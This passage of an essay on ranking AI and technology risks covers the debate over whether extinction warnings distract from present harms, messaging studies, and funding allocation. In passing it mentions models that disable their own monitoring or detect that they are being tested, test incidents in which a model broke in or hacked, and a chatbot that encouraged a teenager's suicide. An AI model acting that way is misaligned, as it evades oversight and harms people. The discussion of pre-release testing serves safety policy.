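The trade-off depends on how bad dictatorship would be. If devastation would kill 1.2 billion people and a lasting world dictatorship were as bad as 100 million deaths, lowering the risk of devastation by one percentage point would justify adding up to 12 points to the risk of dictatorship. If dictatorship were as bad as devastation, it would justify adding at most one. Nobody can estimate either probability well enough to make this calculation for a real system. Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the disadvantages of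 surveillance and world government, and he accepts that they might outweigh the benefits.

Much more limited measures are available in the meantime. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Compulsory DNA screening would close that gap without surveilling anyone. Bostrom also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA so that nobody needs their own machine to make it.

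### Is technology too broad a cause?

Bostrom's definition of technology includes machines, scientific ideas, ideologies and the design of institutions. By this definition, almost everything people do to one another has a root in technology, and so does every proposed solution, including better government. A narrower definition would exclude institutions but still put vaccines in the same category as nerve gas. A donor or minister who wants to reduce the danger from "technology" therefore has to decide which technologies to restrict and which to support.

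Competition and malice, the rival roots, are hardly more precise. Nobody can abolish either, but people can change particular forms of them. For example, a law that sets a minimum testing period for AI models makes competition less dangerous, and vetting laboratory staff keeps some malicious people away from pathogens.

The claim is more useful as a way to judge particular inventions. Joy's essay and Bostrom's typology suggest asking whether an invention can copy itself, whether one person could use it to kill thousands, whether anyone could withdraw it after release, and whether a defence already exists. A self-spreading virus looks bad on all four, while a better air filter looks harmless. These questions don't cover some dangers, such as AI-driven job loss, which comes from ordinary companies using a product as its makers intended.

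AI is also a broad category, but governments can act on it more easily than on technology in general. The most capable models require large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A government can restrict sales of those chips, inspect the data centres that use them and test the models before deployment.

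## Must one problem be chosen over the rest?

Some critics think warnings about human extinction are harmful because they draw attention away from what AI is already doing to people. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says technology leaders market their products as superintelligent instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar charge in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), and names environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers among the harms that companies would rather not discuss.

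If they are right, putting loss of control first makes other problems worse. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the charge depends on several steps. Talk of extinction has to cause something, such as more hype and investment, and the hype then has to draw attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the growing worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms, as could warnings that discuss only imaginary future systems and play down current problems.

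### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

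The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for this, the fall was just short of significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error makes a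 fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But participants could rate every danger as serious, while foundations have to divide limited money and newspapers have limited space on the front page. The experiments also measured opinions right after a few minutes of reading, so they can't show what years of coverage do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulation and what institutions discuss.

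### Newsrooms, laws and budgets

Attention may be more limited than worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked people's worries, news coverage and Twitter posts in the United States, Italy and China during the Covid-19 pandemic. As worry about the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change didn't. Stories about AI causing human extinction could therefore push other AI stories out of the news even if readers remained just as worried about AI's present harms. They could also lead to more coverage of those harms, since an editor interested in one danger of AI may commission articles about others.

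Extinction has not dominated news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks made up 50.6% of them and existential risks 7.24%. We can't tell from these shares what editors would otherwise have printed, or which stories made the front page.

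American lawmakers also write more about present harms. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. The table shows how many mention each risk, and how many of those describe specific measures in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
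|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Bender has a point about the environment, which federal documents rarely mention and almost never address in detail. But they mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals just as rarely, so that risk can hardly have crowded out the environment. The crowding-out argument is stronger if dangerous capabilities and weapons count as extinction concerns, though many people worry about these without expecting extinction. The sample leaves out general laws on pollution, employment and discrimination, and it ends before the incidents of summer 2026.

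State laws show a similar pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had passed 109 AI laws that year by July. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI, and very few dealt with the most advanced models. Brennen also describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, including in Colorado, where legislators cut back a law they had passed in 2024. The critics fear this kind of loss, but laws on advanced models were too rare to be a likely cause. Federal pressure is a better explanation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but spared laws on child safety.

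There is less evidence on funding. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings became prominent, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. But this is only one funder, so the warnings could still have drawn money away from such work elsewhere, and the foundation might have given even more without them.

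Arvind Narayanan once argued that worrying about extinction distracts from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He thinks people focused on extinction and people focused on present harms have often helped each other in policy debates, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. On the evidence so far, the distraction argument is weak as a general claim but stronger against particular companies that use talk of future dangers to avoid responsibility for present ones.

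### Which warnings move people

A campaigner who ranks extinction first might still do better to talk about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last overall. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

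The researchers want AI regulation, including rules against catastrophic risks, and argue that campaigners need to mobilise the public to demand it. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and another works for Blue State, a campaigns agency. They therefore had a reason to look for messages that work, but no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly.

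The method has limits too. Because people had to choose between messages, a theme could come last and still persuade many of them. Three messages are a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Nobody had to act on a message by signing a petition or calling a politician. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

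Longer arguments about extinction can persuade people who choose to listen. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 89 people answered the same questions before and after the discussion. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The audience was already unusually worried, so its response is weak evidence of how the wider public would react.

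Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, a law passed after a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide might require companies to test every model before release. But they admit that such campaigns could stop at shallow measures like age limits. The 14 chatbot laws of 2026 suggest this is a real danger. Most require a warning that the chatbot isn't human and some protection against self-harm and sexual content. As of July, only a bill still before California's legislature would add risk assessments before release.

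Popular warnings can win support for action without producing the measures that would help most. A warning's popularity also does not show that the danger it describes is the largest, so funders still have to decide how much weight to give each problem.

### Dividing money when the ranking is uncertain

A funder who can't be sure which problem comes first doesn't have to give everything to one of them. The case for dividing the money depends on how quickly returns shrink as spending grows. If every doubling of spending on a problem does the same amount of good, as the formula for comparing problems usually assumes, the benefit is proportional to the logarithm of spending:

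benefit = weight × ln(spending)

A problem has a higher weight if it is larger or easier to solve. Spending an extra $1 million on it adds a benefit roughly equal to its weight divided by current spending in millions of dollars.

Suppose a funder has $100 million for three problems with weights of 6, 3 and 1, and nobody else funds them. The best split is $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. An extra $1 million would then add 0.1 units of benefit to any of the three (6/60 = 3/30 = 1/10), so moving money between them can't help. With an equal split of about $33 million each, an extra $1 million would add 0.18 units to the first problem but only 0.03 to the third, so the funder should move money to the first.

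The funder can account for uncertainty about the ranking by averaging the possible weights. If the funder thinks weights of 9, 2 and 1 are as likely to be right as weights of 3, 4 and 1, the averages are 6, 3 and 1, and the split stays the same. The second problem gets $30 million even though its average weight is lower than the first's, because it might turn out to be more important.

Dividing the money also limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose the true weights are 3, 6 and 1, so the funder had the top two problems the wrong way round. The $100 million then does as much good as $81 million divided correctly. If the funder had instead put $98 million into the first problem and $1 million into each of the others, the money would have done only as much good as about $10 million divided correctly.

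The last figure is so low because the formula treats a problem with almost no money as a disaster. In reality, other people usually fund it too, so the funder should consider total spending. If others already spend $50 million, $40 million and $10 million on the three problems, our funder should give $70 million, $20 million and $10 million to bring the totals to $120 million, $60 million and $20 million. The logarithm is also only an assumption. If returns hardly shrink as spending grows, the funder should put nearly everything into the best problem.

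### When to concentrate on one problem

Small donors usually do more good by picking one problem, because their gifts are too small to reduce the returns noticeably. If others spend $50 million, $40 million and $10 million on three problems, an extra $1 million adds about 0.12 units of benefit on the first, 0.075 on the second and 0.10 on the third. Giving it all to the first does about 14% more good than dividing it 60:30:10. Extra money does the most good on the first problem until that problem has received another $10 million, so a donor with $1,000 has no financial reason to split it.

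That donor might still be wrong about which problem is best to fund. Splitting the money would make it more likely that some goes to the right problem, but also that some goes to the wrong one. On average, the donor does the most good by giving all $1,000 to their best guess. Splitting makes sense for people who would be unhappy to have backed the wrong problem entirely, though that reason has more to do with the donor's feelings than with the people the money helps.

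A larger funder may also have to concentrate its spending when a project has a minimum cost. A funder with $60 million may have to choose between a $50 million vaccine trial and modest funding for several other problems.

Careers are harder to divide than money. Suppose it takes five years to become useful in a field. Someone who spends a 40-year career on one problem has 35 useful years, while someone who switches halfway has 30 and also loses contacts and experience. Skills such as law or statistics carry over between problems, so people who have them lose less by switching.

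But people who choose from the same list can crowd into the same field. If 1,000 graduates all joined the roughly 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, the value of one more person there would halve under the logarithmic formula. Each graduate should probably specialise, but they shouldn't all choose the same field, so each needs to know what others are likely to choose as well as which problem looks largest.

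### Separate budgets for different moral outlooks

Averaging the weights works badly when people disagree about what counts. Suppose a funder is 90% confident in the weights of 6, 3 and 1, but gives a 10% chance to a moral outlook that counts all future generations and raises the weight of the first problem, AI safety, to 6,000. The average weight for AI safety becomes 605.4 (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6,000), so it gets $99.3 million of the $100 million because of an outlook the funder thinks is probably wrong.

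Worldview diversification avoids this by giving each plausible moral outlook its own budget. Coefficient Giving made the practice well known. One budget might go to helping people alive today, another to protecting future generations and another to reducing animal suffering, with each spent on whatever looks best by that outlook's standards. In the example, the outlook that counts future generations would get $10 million, practically all of it for AI safety. The other $90 million would be split by the original weights, so AI safety would get $64 million in total, the second problem $27 million and the third $9 million.

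Supporters of the practice argue that a funder who works in several areas builds up knowledge in each and can move quickly if one becomes more urgent. They add that people with different values may be more willing to cooperate with a funder who takes all their concerns seriously. They also argue that there may be no correct way to compare a unit of benefit in one moral outlook with a unit in another, so the figure of 6,000 may only reflect the choice of units.

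Critics reply that separate budgets ignore how much is at stake. If there is a 10% chance that AI safety matters a thousand times more than the funder thought, limiting that outlook to a tenth of the money could be a terrible mistake. A government that budgeted this way would spend only a tenth of its safety budget on a dam with a 10% risk of collapse, however many people lived below it. The reply is strong when outlooks differ mainly about facts, such as how likely extinction is, because facts give them a common scale. It is weaker for purely moral disagreements.

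The shares can also be arbitrary. If every moral outlook gets an equal budget, someone can increase the money for future generations by splitting the outlook that favors them into two. Basing each share on how likely the outlook is to be right prevents this, but the funder then has to guess those likelihoods. Fixed shares may also keep money in an area after its good projects have run out.

Another objection is that separate budgets can waste money by missing deals that every outlook would welcome. The next example includes such a deal.

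### Measures that suit several rankings

Three hypothetical funders have $10 million each and disagree about whether loss of control, bioterrorism or job loss is the most pressing. The first gives the three problems weights of 6, 3 and 1 respectively, the second 3, 6 and 1, and the third 2, 2 and 6. The table scores four ways to spend $10 million by multiplying each weight by the percentage of that problem solved. All the figures are invented.

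| Measure | What it solves | Score for the control-first funder | Score for the bioterrorism-first funder | Score for the jobs-first funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 6% of loss of control | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Protective equipment | 6% of bioterrorism | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| Wage insurance | 6% of job loss | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Testing models before release | 4% of loss of control and 3% of bioterrorism | 33 | 30 | 14 |

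Testing has the highest average score, but it is no funder's favourite. If the funders decide separately, each pays for its favourite, and the total comes to 60 by each funder's own scoring. If the control-first and bioterrorism-first funders both pay for testing instead, the total rises to 72 for the control-first funder, 66 for the bioterrorism-first funder and 64 for the jobs-first funder, assuming that the second $10 million for testing achieves as much as the first. Neither would switch alone, because it would lose by doing so. Funders who disagree therefore have a reason to negotiate, as do the managers of separate budgets within one organisation.

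Testing AI models before release could help with several of these risks at once. The same evaluators can check whether a model helps with biological weapons, breaks into computers or disables its own monitoring. Compulsory tests by outsiders would also partly address Gebru's complaint about self-regulation, and they could cover present harms such as discrimination or encouraging self-harm.

But tests can cause harm, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in and the British hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. Evaluators need to confirm that a model is cut off from the internet before they remove its safeguards. Passing a test may also create false confidence, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. A $5 million test would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue but 10% for one with $50 million, so a badly designed rule could concentrate power. Limiting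 the rule to the most capable models would avoid most of that problem, because few small companies build them.

Better disease surveillance, such as regular sequencing of waste water, also makes sense under several rankings of the risks, because it helps whatever the cause of an outbreak. Someone who puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and someone who puts it at 1.5% could both support it. But an early warning helps only if someone acts on it, so surveillance also needs masks, vaccines and hospital plans.

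The privacy risk is small when a sample comes from a whole city's sewers, but is larger when it comes from a single building, where officials might learn about residents' illnesses or drug use. The law could restrict sampling to large areas and ban the police from using the results. Publishing the full genetic sequence of a dangerous new virus is a harder choice, since it helps vaccine makers but could also help someone copy the virus.

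Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden safety failure whether it threatens customers or everyone, and protecting them costs little. Liability works well for ordinary harms, because having to pay for them gives a company a reason to prevent them. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't pay for millions of deaths.

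None of these measures does much about job loss. People who rank job loss first may support them, but they would reasonably want something in return, such as wage insurance or better data on which jobs companies are automating. Those data would cost little to collect and could show both how fast workers are losing jobs and how far AI companies have automated their own research.
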